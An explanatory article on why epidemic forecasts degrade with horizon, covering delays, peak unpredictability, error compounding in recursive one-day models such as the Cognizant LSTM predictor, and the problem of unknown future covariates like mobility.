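Most deaths two weeks from now will come from infections that have already happened, whereas the cases counted then will come entirely from infections that haven't happened yet. Many of the people who will die are also in the case count already, which gives forecasters an early signal that they don't have for cases. And because the deaths on one day come from infections spread over several weeks, a sudden change in transmission affects the death count only gradually. This probably explains much of why models for Germany and Poland could predict deaths further ahead than cases. Changes in testing, which affect cases more than deaths, may explain some of it too.

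The advantage in forecasting deaths depends on how well the forecaster can estimate past infections. Penn and colleagues imagined a measure that stopped all transmission in the United Kingdom on 17 March 2020. People already infected would still have died, and because the researchers assumed no knowledge of the death counts, their predicted range extended to about 2.5 times the deaths that actually occurred. A similar problem arises in small outbreaks. *Detecting Presymptomatic Infection Is Necessary to Forecast Major Epidemics* shows that uncertainty about how many people are infected but not yet showing symptoms can alone cause errors in predicting whether an outbreak will become a major epidemic.

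Delays also hide turning points that have already happened. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* retrospectively fitted growth curves to successively longer stretches of data from the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto. The fits could have revealed three turning points, but not until ten, five and seven days after they occurred.

### Why the peak is hard to place in advance

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, asked whether anyone can forecast the turning point of an epidemic precisely while it is still spreading. Their abstract begins "No, they can't." They added a compartment for confined people to the SIR model. Susceptible people enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p, either because their work requires it or because they break the rules. While few people in the whole population have been infected, the growth rate eventually settles at

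β × p/(p + q) − (r + μ)

where β is the transmission rate and r + μ is the rate at which infected people recover or die. If this is negative, confinement makes infections peak and decline. If it is positive, confinement slows the epidemic, but growth continues until the susceptible population runs low. The case curve bends downwards in both situations, so the bend alone doesn't show which one a country is in.

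Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spain's active cases from 1 to 29 March 2020. The curve matched the data well, but the 95% range for the following weeks included both a flattening epidemic and continued exponential growth. Confinement led to a peak in only 26% of the fitted versions. Active cases peaked around 18 April, but the government had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, so we can't tell from the outcome whether 26% was a reasonable estimate for the earlier measures.

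They then repeated the exercise with data from the model itself, free of errors and gaps. With β = 0.425, p = 0.007, q = 0.062 and r + μ = 0.021 per day, cases keep growing. Lowering p alone to 0.003 makes the long-run growth rate slightly negative. After 18 days of confinement, about as long as Spain's had lasted by 29 March, active cases in the two versions differ by only 6%. Four weeks later they differ by 59%, and only the version with the lower p will peak because of confinement, after 87 days.

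Castro and colleagues overstate their case when they take the wide range of forecasts from their error-free data as proof that better data can't solve the problem. Their fitting method allows for noise whether or not the data contain any, and exact data from a model that the forecaster knows to be correct would in principle determine all four values. The epidemic did not come under control, and the fit gave only a 3% chance that it would, though it left the epidemic's eventual size uncertain. But in practice no health department has data accurate to within a few per cent, and differences of that size determine whether an epidemic comes under control.

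Prasse, Achterberg and Van Mieghem (2022), in *Accuracy of predicting epidemic outbreaks*, explain the same difficulty for an epidemic with constant transmission rates and no confinement. Its cumulative infections roughly follow a logistic curve:

f(t) = F / (1 + e^(−K(t − t₀)))

In a logistic model, the total number of infections by day t is F / (1 + e^(−K·(t − t₀))), where F is the final total, K is the early growth rate and t₀ is the day on which new infections peak. Long before the peak, this is almost the same as F × e^(−K·t₀) × e^(K·t), an exponential curve in which F and t₀ affect only the constant factor F × e^(−K·t₀). Since different pairs of F and t₀ can give the same factor, a large epidemic that peaks late can look almost the same at first as a small one that peaks early.

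Prasse and colleagues show that three equally spaced points determine the whole curve, and they calculate how strongly an error in the last point affects it. In one of their examples, K is 0.5 and the peak comes on day 15. Their formula gives the following estimates of the final total when the forecaster knows the cumulative count exactly at the start and halfway to the forecast origin, but has the latest count wrong by 1%:

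| Forecast origin | Latest count 1% too low | Latest count 1% too high |
|---|---|---|
| Day 5 | 25% of the true total | no logistic curve fits |
| Day 10 | 86% | 118% |
| Day 15 | 98% | 102% |

They conclude that accurate long-term forecasts are possible only after new infections peak. *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (2020) proves a similar limit. In a very large population, no method can learn the eventual size of an SIR epidemic from its case counts until about two thirds of the time to the peak has passed, which is day 10 in the example. In *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, the projected final size of the 2015–16 Zika outbreaks in Brazil also stabilized only once the data extended slightly past the turning point.

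*Tracking and forecasting milepost moments of the epidemic in the early-outbreak* describes one apparent success, a model of COVID-19 in mainland China outside Hubei province. Using data up to 2 February 2020, the model correctly predicted that the number of hospital patients would peak on 11 February. The forecast was for only nine days ahead, under very strict controls, and the number of people in hospital peaks later than new infections do. The result therefore doesn't contradict the theory, but it shows that saying peaks can't be predicted is too sweeping for short horizons.

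How an epidemic will end remains uncertain even after the peak. Castro and colleagues used Spanish data up to 9 May, three weeks after the peak, to estimate when active cases would fall below 1,000, and their estimates still spanned about three months.

### Measuring predictability without a model

All these results assume particular equations. In *On the predictability of infectious disease outbreaks*, Scarpino and Petri (2019) instead looked for regularity directly in more than 25 years of weekly case counts from US states for nine diseases: chlamydia, dengue, gonorrhoea, hepatitis A, influenza, measles, mumps, polio and whooping cough.

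Their measure, permutation entropy, uses only the order of neighbouring values. Three consecutive weekly counts can come in six orders, such as lowest–middle–highest or highest–lowest–middle. The researchers counted how often each order appears in a series and calculated

H = −(sum over all orders of p × log p) / log(number of possible orders)

where p is the share of each order. Predictability is 1 − H. It is 0 if all the orders are equally common, as in pure noise, and 1 if only one ever appears. (Scarpino and Petri also tried longer runs than three and kept the length that gave the lowest entropy.)

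For every disease, predictability fell as the time series got longer. The rate of decline differed between diseases and depended mainly on R₀. Over 16 weeks, predictability varied about as much between states as between diseases. Scarpino and Petri still concluded that forecasts of most single outbreaks are likely to succeed, because those outbreaks were regular enough to predict. Their result is much more hopeful than the one Castro and colleagues reached.

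The two results are compatible because permutation entropy does not measure the size of changes. A series can therefore be completely regular by this measure while its level two weeks ahead remains very uncertain. The town's cases rise on every one of the first ten days, so every three-day run has the same order and predictability is 1, the maximum. Yet the growth model's forecast from day 7 was 135 cases too high a week later.

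Scarpino and Petri plot predictability against the length of the data series, not the forecast horizon, so their main result doesn't directly show how many weeks ahead anyone can forecast. They attribute the decline in predictability over longer series to rules that change over time, so it isn't mainly evidence about epidemics under constant conditions. They point out that in systems with fixed rules, including chaotic ones, predictability stays constant or improves as data accumulate. They also found that measles became less predictable after vaccination began. *Predictability limit of partially observed systems* repeated the analysis for eight of the diseases and found that measured predictability also fell when the series included only a sample of the reported infections.

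The paper's preprint, Scarpino and Petri (2017), cites other researchers' studies of actual forecasts. One found a sharp limit to how far ahead forecasts of whooping cough in Massachusetts were accurate. Another found that short-term forecasts of six childhood diseases in Mexico were often very accurate, but long-term forecasts deteriorated quickly.

### Is there a prediction horizon?

How far ahead an epidemic can be predicted depends on the accuracy required, although results like these have encouraged the idea of a fixed limit beyond which forecasting fails. The summary of *The Uncertain Future in How a Virus Spreads*, a commentary by Castro's co-author Manrubia, describes pandemic predictions as "impossible for longer timescales". Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, a review of research across many fields, define the predictable time horizon more carefully,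 as the average time for which a forecast stays above a chosen level of accuracy. With the growth rate 0.02 too high, a forecast stays within 10% of the truth for about five days, within 25% for 11 days and within 50% for 20 days. Halving the error in the growth rate doubles all three. This arithmetic produces no sudden limit, and in the shock model with a = 0.95, someone who can accept an error spread of 3.2 times the one-day value faces no limit.

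The horizon also depends on what the forecaster is trying to predict. The final size of an SIR epidemic, the share of people who ever catch the disease, has no date in it. *The SIR model of an epidemic* (2021) derives a direct relation between the susceptible and removed shares of the population that holds at every moment, whatever the speed of the epidemic. If almost everyone is susceptible at the start, the final share z satisfies

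z = 1 − e^(−R₀ × z)

With the town's R₀ of 1.5, the final share infected, z, is about 58%. Raising β from 0.30 to 0.32 increases the daily growth factor from 1.10 to 1.12. After 28 days of growth at these rates, the number of infectious people would be 66% higher with the larger β. The same change in β raises z only to 64%.

This works only if the forecaster knows R₀, and the forecaster can't work it out from the early case curve alone. A growth factor of 1.10 is compatible with an average infectious period of two, five or ten days, which would give final shares of 31%, 58% and 80%. The forecaster needs separate evidence about how long people stay infectious, or has to wait until the curve bends, as the proof in *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* implies.

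Chance can also stop an outbreak before it becomes an epidemic. In *Quantum-like approaches unveil the intrinsic limits of predictability in compartmental models*, Rojas-Venegas, Gallarta-Sáenz and colleagues (2024) calculated the probability of every possible course of an SIR epidemic in a population of 100 with an R₀ of 6. Either the disease died out almost at once, or the epidemic ended close to the size that the ordinary equations predict. The number infected at a given time was most uncertain around the peak and much less uncertain at the very beginning and end. Once such an epidemic has taken hold, its final size is easier to forecast than the number of people who will be ill in three weeks.

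Predicting whether a disease will take hold can be useful in itself. Pérez-Reche, Neri and colleagues (2012) watched a fungus spread between dots of nutrient gel for 21 days in *Prediction of invasion from the early stage of an epidemic*, and used the early spread to estimate the probability that it would eventually cross a larger area. They needed only the probability that the fungus passes from one dot to its neighbour, not a prediction of when it would reach any dot.

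When R₀ is below 1, every outbreak eventually dies out, but its final size is very hard to predict. Drake (2005) showed in *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* that even if the forecaster knows the transmission and removal rates exactly, the standard deviation of the final size exceeds the mean unless infected people recover or enter isolation at more than 2.41 times the rate at which they infect others. With an R₀ of 0.8, an outbreak that starts from one case infects five people on average, including the first, with a standard deviation of 13.

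## What goes wrong when a one-day model runs on its own predictions

A one-day model can produce a three-week forecast only through recursive forecasting. In each round, the model predicts one day ahead, then its prediction is added to the lookback window and the oldest value is dropped. A three-week forecast therefore takes 21 rounds.

If a linear model is correct, running it on its own predictions gives the best possible forecast at every horizon. In the shock model from the previous section, the best forecast for h days ahead is the average of all possible outcomes, which is a^h times today's count. Running the one-day model h times gives exactly this number, because each run multiplies the count by a. The error still grows with the horizon, but only because of shocks that no forecaster could have predicted.

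Ben Taieb and Atiya (2016), in *A Bias and Variance Analysis for Multi-Step-Ahead Time Series Forecasting*, worked out what changes when the relation between one day and the next is curved. If f is that relation and σ the typical size of a shock, even a perfect one-day model misses the average outcome two days ahead by about

½ × σ² × f″

where f″, the second derivative, measures how sharply f bends. For a straight line it is zero. For an epidemic that slows as it grows, suppose f(x) = 1.2x − x²/2000, which gives growth of 10% a day at 200 cases and levels off at 400. With shocks of about 20 cases, the loop forecasts 239.8 cases two days ahead, and the true average is 239.6. More data would not remove this bias, as *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, notes for nonlinear models in general, but here it amounts to a fifth of a case.

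Recursion also has a good record in economics. *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods* (Marcellino, Stock and Watson, 2006) tested linear models on 170 monthly US series from 1959 to 2002. Recursive forecasts typically beat those from models fitted separately to each horizon, and their relative performance improved at longer horizons. Economic series behave differently from epidemics, but this result suggests that feeding predictions back into a model is not harmful in itself.

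The harm comes from model errors that one-day training does not detect. Green, Day and colleagues (2025) show in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* that, with the right one-step coefficients, a linear model that takes two past values can match any linear two-step forecast from the same inputs. One-day training may settle on other coefficients because it does not account for the second day.

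### How an error stays in the loop

Suppose a model predicts the town's next daily growth factor by averaging the last three. Cases normally grow by a factor of 1.10 a day, but a large wedding raises the last observed factor to 1.16. Growth then returns to 1.10. In the table, italics mark the model's predictions.

| Day ahead | Growth factors in the window | Predicted factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10, 1.10, 1.16 | 1.120 |
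| 2 | 1.10, 1.16, *1.120* | 1.127 |
| 3 | 1.16, *1.120*, *1.127* | 1.136 |
| 4 | *1.120*, *1.127*, *1.136* | 1.127 |

The observed 1.16 has left the window by the fourth day, but the predictions now in the window were calculated partly from it. The predicted factors settle at 1.13, and the forecast for day 21 is about 74% too high. In a one-day test with a moving origin, the same model would miss by 0.02 on three days and then be exactly right again, because the window would fill with true factors of 1.10 instead of the model's own predictions.

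Neural networks can have a further problem called exposure bias, the mismatch between training on true histories and running on self-generated ones. Real growth factors vary sharply from day to day, whereas a model's predictions tend to be close to averages and form a much smoother series. After a week or two of rollout, the input window may be unlike anything in the training data. A simple average treats any three numbers in the same way, but a neural network might not, and the training loss doesn't constrain its output on such unfamiliar inputs.

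In *Exposure Bias as Epistemic Underidentification in Recursive Forecasting*, Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho (2026) tested how much input windows of real data differ from those in a rollout, where a model runs on its own predictions. They trained a simple linear classifier to tell the two apart. Its accuracy generally rose as the rollout got longer, strongly on readings from an electrical transformer but only weakly on weather data. They also proved that two models with the same one-step error can produce different rollouts. Their experiments did not include epidemics, so the size of the effect in epidemic forecasting is unclear.

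*Reviving Error Correction in Modern Deep Time-Series Forecasting* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) tested TimeMixer, a recent neural forecaster, on the same transformer readings. Its error was up to 28.8% higher when it ran on its own predictions than when it received true values in each round. Only part of that gap comes from the model's own errors, because the true values also reflect shocks after the forecast origin, and even a perfect model would do better with them. In the shock model with a = 1, a perfect 21-day forecast has 4.6 times the error of a forecast that starts from the true count every day. In a separate comparison in the same paper, recursive forecasts matched or beat direct ones in seven of 12 cases.

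### Why one-day training misses a 2% bias

Suppose the reported counts scatter by 20% around the town's true level, and a model knows today's true level but uses a growth factor that is 2% too high. The two sources of error are independent, so their squares add up:

√(20² + 2²) = 20.1

The bias raises the typical one-day error only from 20% to 20.1%. After 21 days, the forecast is 52% too high, and the typical error, including reporting noise, is 55%. In *The Granularity Paradox*, Moreira (2026) expresses the error from a compounding bias as the difference between φ^h and (φ + δ)^h, where φ is the true one-step coefficient, δ is the bias and h is the number of steps.

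A larger test set would reveal the bias, but it would need about 1,600 days of independent errors. The bias adds 4 to the average squared error (in squared percentage points), while the daily difference between the two models' squared errors has a standard deviation of about 80, so the average difference would take that many days to reach twice its standard error. Pooling many countries would help only if the model had the same bias in all of them.

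One-day error also doesn't show whether a model's mistakes point in the same direction. A model whose growth factor is always 2% too high has the same one-day error as a model whose factor is randomly 2% too high or too low. Over 21 days, the constant bias compounds to an error of 52%, while the random mistakes largely cancel and leave an error of about 9%.

The number of steps alone doesn't determine how large the error becomes. Moreira forecast a year of Portuguese public spending on IT services in 365 daily steps. Holt–Winters, a classical method that extends trends and seasonal patterns, missed the total by 426%, but an LSTM missed it by only 4%. The LSTM result comes from a single random starting point, and errors in a yearly total can cancel, so it is weak evidence that LSTMs are safe to run this way.

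### The Cognizant predictor

In *From Prediction to Prescription*, Miikkulainen, Francon and colleagues (2020) trained a model to predict one day ahead, then ran it on its own predictions for up to 180 days. They wanted software that would recommend non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs), such as closing schools or limiting gatherings, so they needed a model to estimate how many cases each policy would lead to. They built the model from LSTMs and trained it on case counts and policies from Oxford University's tracker of government responses.

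The predictor uses 21 days of growth factors and 21 days of settings for eight NPIs, each on a scale from 0 (no measures) to 2, 3 or 4. The growth factor is the seven-day average of new cases divided by the previous day's average. Moving the average forward a day replaces only one of its seven counts, so 20% noise in the daily counts becomes only about 4% noise in the growth factor if cases are flat. A 2% bias would then raise the one-day error from 4.0% to 4.5%, which is easier to notice than the same bias against 20% noise.

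However, the smoothing makes it harder to recover daily case counts. The researchers calculate each day's count by adding seven times the predicted change in the seven-day average to the count from a week earlier. A growth factor that is 2% too high therefore makes the first day's forecast too high by 14% of the average daily count. If cases are flat and the bias persists, the forecast of the two-week total is 23% too high.

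The predictor splits each growth factor into two parts:

growth factor = (1 − g) × h

One LSTM calculates h, the epidemic's own growth, from past growth factors. Another calculates g, the reduction due to NPIs, from the policy settings. If h is 1.25 and g is 0.12, the growth factor is 1.10. If stricter measures raise g to 0.28, the growth factor falls to 0.90.

The researchers added several constraints to keep the output plausible with so little data:

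- g stays between 0 and 1, and h can't be negative.
- Stricter measures can never lower g, because the researchers made all but one of the adjustable numbers in that LSTM non-negative.
- For training, any growth factor above 2 counts as 2.
- A separate multiplier, the share of the population not yet recorded as a case, slows growth as cases accumulate. In the town, it would be 0.99 on day 7.

These constraints prevent absurd forecasts but still allow large errors. Daily growth factors of 0.97 and 1.05 both satisfy them, yet over 21 days the first roughly halves the number of cases and the second multiplies it by 2.8.

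Training minimized the average absolute error in predicting the next day's growth factor. The researchers also used one-day error, on a random tenth of the data, to decide when to stop training, so neither step used forecasts that the model made from its own earlier predictions.

### How quickly the observed data run out

To forecast further ahead, the researchers fed each predicted growth factor back into the 21-day window, along with an assumed schedule of future NPIs. The observed growth factors soon disappear:

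| Day ahead | Predicted factors in the window | Share of the window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 21 | 0% |
| 7 | 6 of 21 | 29% |
| 14 | 13 of 21 | 62% |
| 21 | 20 of 21 | 95% |
| 22 | 21 of 21 | 100% |

The predictions also fill the most recent days in the window, which probably matter most for the next day's growth. In a 180-day rollout, the model predicts the last 159 days without any observed growth factors.

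Miikkulainen and colleagues regarded their 180-day forecasts as meaningful because predicted cases fell to zero under strict measures, and rose and then declined without any. Much of this pattern follows from the model's constraints. If strict measures keep the growth factor below 1, cases must die out, and if growth continues, the population multiplier eventually stops it. The forecasts started on 18 April 2020, and the researchers could compare only the first 14 days with actual counts.

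The researchers' retrospective test shows that a plausible curve can be far off. For Italy on 16 March 2020, the predictor forecast far fewer cases under a full lockdown than the country later recorded, although its lockdown had officially begun. The researchers suggest that people may not have followed the rules strictly then. Differences between Italy and the countries that dominated the training data could also have contributed.

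The researchers estimated uncertainty by fitting a second model to the predictor's one-day errors. In each of 100 rollouts, they drew each day's growth factor at random from the range this model gave and fed it back into the input window. In 17 countries with relatively accurate predictions, the 95% intervals contained 93% of next-day growth factors. This doesn't establish that the intervals are reliable after two weeks. Because the researchers made a fresh draw each day, high and low draws partly cancel, and the rollouts will span too narrow a range if the predictor is steadily wrong in one direction.

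### Nearly equal at one day, far apart at two weeks

The main test covered the 20 countries with the most cases. The researchers trained five kinds of model on data up to 6 May 2020 and forecast the following 14 days. The table shows averages over ten training runs. The two-week error is the gap between a country's predicted and actual 14-day totals, divided by the actual total, so 0.42 means 42%. For the last column, the researchers ranked the models from 0 (best) to 4 in each country.

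| Model | One-day error in growth factor | Two-week error | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognizant LSTM | 0.510 | 0.42 | 1.46 |
| Random forest | 0.512 | 0.95 | 1.98 |
| Support vector regression | 0.520 | 0.71 | 1.76 |
| Feed-forward neural network | 0.769 | 2.47 | 3.19 |
| Linear regression | 0.902 | 0.64 | 1.63 |

The random forest, which averages many decision trees, had almost the same error as the LSTM at one day but more than twice its error at two weeks. Linear regression was the worst of the five methods at one day but second best at two weeks. Someone choosing among the four standard methods by one-day error would have picked the random forest, which was much less accurate than linear regression over two weeks.

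A one-day error of 0.51 is very large for a growth factor that is usually close to 1. It probably comes mostly from a few extreme days, since the researchers capped growth factors at 2 in the training data but not in the test data. In their separate test on 17 countries, where they removed such days, the LSTM's average error was only 0.034. If extreme days dominate the one-day score, three models that do equally badly on those days will have nearly the same score, even if they differ greatly on ordinary days. With flat cases, a steady 3.3% error in the growth factor is enough to produce a 42% error in the two-week total, but a difference that small can't be seen in the one-day scores.

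The LSTM's lead at two weeks is less impressive than it looks. Its average rank was only slightly better than linear regression's, so its advantage must have come largely from avoiding very large misses in some countries. The researchers credit the split and the constraints, which they designed for epidemics, but the comparison includes no LSTM without them, and they ran the four other methods with default settings. The comparison also lacks a persistence baseline, such as a forecast that repeats the last seven-day average. That forecast would miss a two-week total by 42%, the LSTM's average error, only if cases fell by about 3% a day or rose by about 5% a day throughout. In countries where cases changed more slowly, its error would have been smaller.

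### Why next-day accuracy says so little

Next-day scores can look excellent because the forecaster already has most of the data that determine the answer. For tomorrow's seven-day average, health authorities have already reported six of the seven daily counts.

The graph network that Kapoor and colleagues trained on US counties had a similar advantage, because it predicted only the daily change in each county's count and added it to the previous day's true count. The counts were apparently running totals, which change little from one day to the next, so both the network and persistence could reach a near-perfect correlation with the true counts. The network's predicted changes had a correlation of only 0.22 with the actual changes, compared with 0.19 for a baseline that repeated the previous day's change. The network's logarithmic error on the totals was only 14% lower than that baseline's.

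Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that a high correlation on the totals was trivial to achieve, and they left longer horizons to future work. A 21-day rollout would start from the last true total and add 21 predicted daily changes, so its accuracy would depend entirely on those changes, which the network predicted poorly. Daily reporting noise explains some of the low correlation on the changes and would partly cancel over three weeks, but a steady error in the predictions would not.

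Hssayeni, Chala and colleagues (2021), in *The forecast of COVID-19 spread risk at the county level*, criticized next-day forecasting on these grounds and instead trained an LSTM to predict each county's total new cases over the next two weeks. On 531 counties between August 2020 and January 2021, its predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with the actual totals. The graph network's correlation was higher, at 0.9980, but the LSTM predicted two weeks of cases without any counts from those weeks.

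## Inputs from the future that the forecaster does not have

Many epidemic models use covariates, which are inputs other than past case counts, such as mobility, weather or school closures. A covariate value dated after the forecast origin is a future covariate, and the forecaster usually has to find a substitute for it. This problem would remain even if the model never used its own case predictions as inputs. With a perfect equation linking mobility to cases, the forecaster would still need next month's mobility to predict next month's cases.

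### Four kinds of future covariate

Future covariates fall into four kinds: those a forecaster knows in advance, those a forecaster can predict for a while (weather and, less reliably, mobility), those governments decide, and those nobody can foresee in detail.

Weekends, public holidays and school terms are on the calendar, and a model can use them at any horizon.

Weather can be forecast some way ahead, so disease forecasters can use predicted values where observations don't exist yet. In *Nonlinear and delayed impacts of climate on dengue risk in Barbados*, a dengue forecast for October needs rainfall and minimum temperature from May to October. In July, the forecaster has observations for only May and June, and takes the other four months from climate forecasts. By September, only September and October still have to be forecast. *Climate variation and serotype competition drive dengue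 outbreak dynamics in Singapore* used the best approximations of the covariates available on each issue date. Its forecasts got worse between two and eight weeks ahead, but at eight weeks the model with climate and virus types was still 32% better than a seasonal baseline.

Mobility is also partly predictable, because people travel to work on Mondays and stay at home on Sundays, but it can change abruptly. In February 2019, a snowstorm closed many schools and workplaces in Seattle. Perofsky, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of human mobility on the citywide transmission dynamics*, estimate that the reproduction numbers of the three most affected kinds of virus fell by 33 to 40% around that time. A weather service can warn of such a storm a few days ahead, but not a month ahead.

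Governments decide when to close schools or limit gatherings, and a forecaster cannot be sure from past data what they will do. Their decisions also depend on the epidemic. A government that sees a forecast of a surge may impose measures that prevent it, and the forecast will then look wrong.

Forecasters can't foresee new variants or sudden changes in behaviour in any detail. They may be confident that some new variant will spread within a year, but they can't know when it will arrive or how well it will evade immunity.

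### When the gap opens

If cases depend on mobility exactly 14 days earlier, a 14-day forecast needs no future mobility data, because cases on day 14 depend on mobility on the day the forecast is made. A 28-day forecast needs future mobility data for days 15 to 28, which is half its span. If mobility data reach the forecaster three days late, the missing data affect the forecast from day 12 instead of day 15.

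*CoviHawkes* (Dukkipati, Gracious and Gupta, 2021), which forecasts daily cases in India, its states and its districts, has such a delay. An LSTM estimates the reproduction number from past mobility and case counts, and the model combines this estimate with recent cases to predict new ones. For any given day, it uses 28 days of mobility data, from 15 to 42 days earlier. The first 15 days of a forecast therefore need no future mobility data, but by day 28, the 13 most recent of the 28 values are missing.

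Without a built-in delay, the gap opens almost at once. Arık, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Sequence Learning for COVID-19 Forecasting*, describe a Google Cloud model for US states and counties. It is a compartmental model whose rates, such as the rate of infection, change from day to day with covariates such as mobility. To calculate a rate for day τ after the origin T, the model uses covariate values from day T + τ − k to day T + τ − 1, where k is the length of the window. With a window of seven days, chosen here only as an illustration, the values run out as follows:

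| Day ahead | Days in the window, counted from the origin | Missing values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 to 0 | 0 of 7 |
| 2 | −5 to 1 | 1 of 7 |
| 4 | −3 to 3 | 3 of 7 |
| 7 | 0 to 6 | 6 of 7 |
| 8 | 1 to 7 | 7 of 7 |

By Arık and colleagues' indexing, a value is first missing from the window on day 2, and the window contains no observed values once the horizon exceeds its length. They write, however, that some values are missing once the horizon exceeds that length.

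The early gap affects the forecast less than the table suggests. In the model's equations, newly infected people become exposed, then infectious but undocumented, then confirmed cases, and each step takes at least a day. So a wrong mobility value that distorts the infection rate on day 2 can't affect confirmed cases before day 4, and most of its effect comes later.

### Substitutes for the missing values

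The simplest substitute for an input's future values is its recent values. *CPAS* (Qian, Alaa and van der Schaar, 2020) describes a planning system that hospitals in the United Kingdom used to anticipate demand for intensive care. The system forecasts COVID-19 admissions up to 30 days ahead, using mobility in six categories of places around each hospital. Unless users enter other values, it assumes that mobility will stay at its average over the last seven days throughout the forecast. A later model, in *Behavior-driven forecasts of neighborhood-level COVID-19 spread in New York City*, likewise takes the latest values available on the forecast date for mobility, indoor contact patterns and the share of infections that get reported, and holds them fixed.

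Holding mobility constant applies the persistence baseline to an input instead of to cases. It works as long as people keep behaving in the same way. Suppose the town of 100,000, with 177 cases a day and a growth factor of 1.10, closes its schools the day after the forecast origin, and the growth factor falls to 0.95 after a delay of 14 days. If we ignore immunity, cases reach about 670 a day on day 14 and then fall to about 330 on day 28. A forecast that holds mobility constant is exactly right up to day 14, but on day 28 it predicts about 2,550 cases, nearly eight times the actual number.

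Arık and colleagues forecast each covariate instead. They used XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. The inputs for each place were the covariate's values over the past seven days and two weeks earlier, along with averages and maxima over periods of three to 21 days. The model can continue a trend or a weekly pattern. But it uses only the covariate's own past, so if a government announces on Friday that schools will close on Monday, the mobility forecast doesn't change.

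For forecasts of up to a few months, Dukkipati and colleagues replayed mobility from earlier periods. They chose four:

- the strict national lockdown from 25 March to 14 April 2020
- a week in December 2020, after India had lifted most restrictions
- the weeks just before the pandemic restrictions, from 15 February to 3 March 2020
- the most recent week, 13 to 19 August 2021.

The future mobility inputs repeated a weekly pattern, made by averaging each period's mobility separately for each day of the week. The model also used its own predicted case counts as inputs. It predicted a large third wave if mobility returned to its pre-pandemic level, and that mild restrictions would work almost as well as a strict lockdown.

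The result for mild restrictions warrants caution because India's strict lockdown came near the start of the epidemic, when cases were still rising from a low level. The training data may therefore have made lockdowns look less effective than they were. Dukkipati and colleagues warn that errors from the substitute values compound over time, and that average mobility leaves out festivals and other mass gatherings. Their model also could not represent a new variant.

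A single substitute path has another drawback, which is that it makes prediction intervals too narrow. The variance of future cases has two parts:

Var(cases) = average of Var(cases | mobility) + Var(average cases | mobility)

The model can estimate the first part from the chance variation in cases along one mobility path. The second part comes from not knowing which path people will follow, and a forecaster who assumes just one path leaves it out. If the town is equally likely to close its schools or leave them open, average cases on day 28 are 330 with schools closed and 2,550 with schools open. That uncertainty alone gives a standard deviation of about 1,100 cases.

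### Testing a model with values from the future

When researchers test a model on past data, they have the complete mobility record, including the days after each forecast origin. If they feed those later values to the model, they measure an accuracy that no forecaster could have achieved at the time. In the town, a correct model given the true mobility predicts 330 cases on day 28, whereas the same model in live use, with mobility held constant, predicts 2,550. The two versions have identical errors up to day 14. Using future mobility data therefore improves long-horizon scores most and makes error appear to grow more slowly than it does.

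*Public mobility data enables COVID-19 forecasting and management* (Ilin, Annan-Phan and colleagues, 2021) tests a model that predicts the daily growth rate of infections from 21 days of mobility data. It compares this model with a version without mobility data at horizons of one to ten days. The forecasts with mobility data used the mobility actually recorded during the forecast period. The table gives the median percentage error in each group of places, where an error is negative if the forecast was too low.

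| Places | Model | 1 day | 5 days | 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US counties | With mobility | 1.0% | 7.0% | 20.8% |
| US counties | Without mobility | 2.8% | 23.8% | 79.5% |
| Italian provinces | With mobility | −0.9% | −1.7% | 13.3% |
| Italian provinces | Without mobility | 5.0% | 45.8% | 168.0% |
| Chinese prefectures | With mobility | −0.4% | 4.2% | 131.1% |
| Chinese prefectures | Without mobility | 1.4% | 16.8% | 128.8% |

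By the tenth day, almost half of the mobility window lay after the forecast origin, and the version without mobility had no information from those days. This may explain part of the mobility model's very large apparent advantage in Italy and the United States. Mobility data probably helps somewhat, since the model that used it also had a smaller error on day 1, when nearly all of its inputs came from the past.

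Ilin and colleagues state their assumption openly, and it suits one purpose they had in mind. An official who can influence mobility may want to know how many cases a given level would produce. But their results don't show how accurate the model would be for someone who has to guess future mobility. They would have needed to test a third version that used a substitute for future mobility, such as the last week's average. The difference in accuracy between that version and the one with true values would be the accuracy lost by not knowing future mobility.

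*Comparative assessment of methods for short-term forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions* reports a similar dependence in forecasts for England. Confirmed cases are a natural covariate for hospital admissions because they tend to come first. Adding them improved the forecasts in some situations, but the benefit varied and depended on consistently good case forecasts.

Dukkipati and colleagues tested CoviHawkes over windows of seven, 14 and 28 days but don't explain which mobility values they used for the last 13 days of the longest window. If they used the observed values, the 28-day scores are too good, while the seven-day and 14-day scores are unaffected.

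Even a perfect mobility forecast helps only while mobility is closely related to transmission, and that relationship changes. Perofsky and colleagues found that mobility in Seattle briefly predicted transmission of the COVID-19 virus when restrictions relaxed, but the association weakened in later waves. Across the 18 viruses they studied, mobility was most predictive when behaviour was changing dramatically and at the start of epidemic waves. Ilin and colleagues used data from the first months of the pandemic, which probably favoured their model. *The role of inter-regional mobility in forecasting SARS-CoV-2 transmission* (2022) reports that including mobility usually made 14-day forecasts for Dutch municipalities more accurate, but made no significant difference in one period.

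Some forecasters avoid covariates for these reasons. Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*, chose methods that need none, both because the relation between covariates and an epidemic can shift during an outbreak and because providers discontinued many mobility and mask-wearing datasets in early 2022. A model that depended on those datasets would have lost its inputs.

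### Forecasts and scenario projections

Forecasters can also state the missing inputs as assumptions. Qian and colleagues expected that future policy might not be learnable from past data, so they let CPAS users enter their own path for future mobility. The output is a scenario projection of hospital admissions. CoviHawkes's four long-term curves are also scenario projections, as are the Cognizant predictor's 180-day runs, which assume a schedule of restrictions.

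Checking a scenario projection is harder than checking a forecast. Suppose a team projects 10,000 hospital admissions if 80% of people get vaccinated, and 20,000 people are admitted. The model may be wrong, or vaccination may have stopped at 60%.

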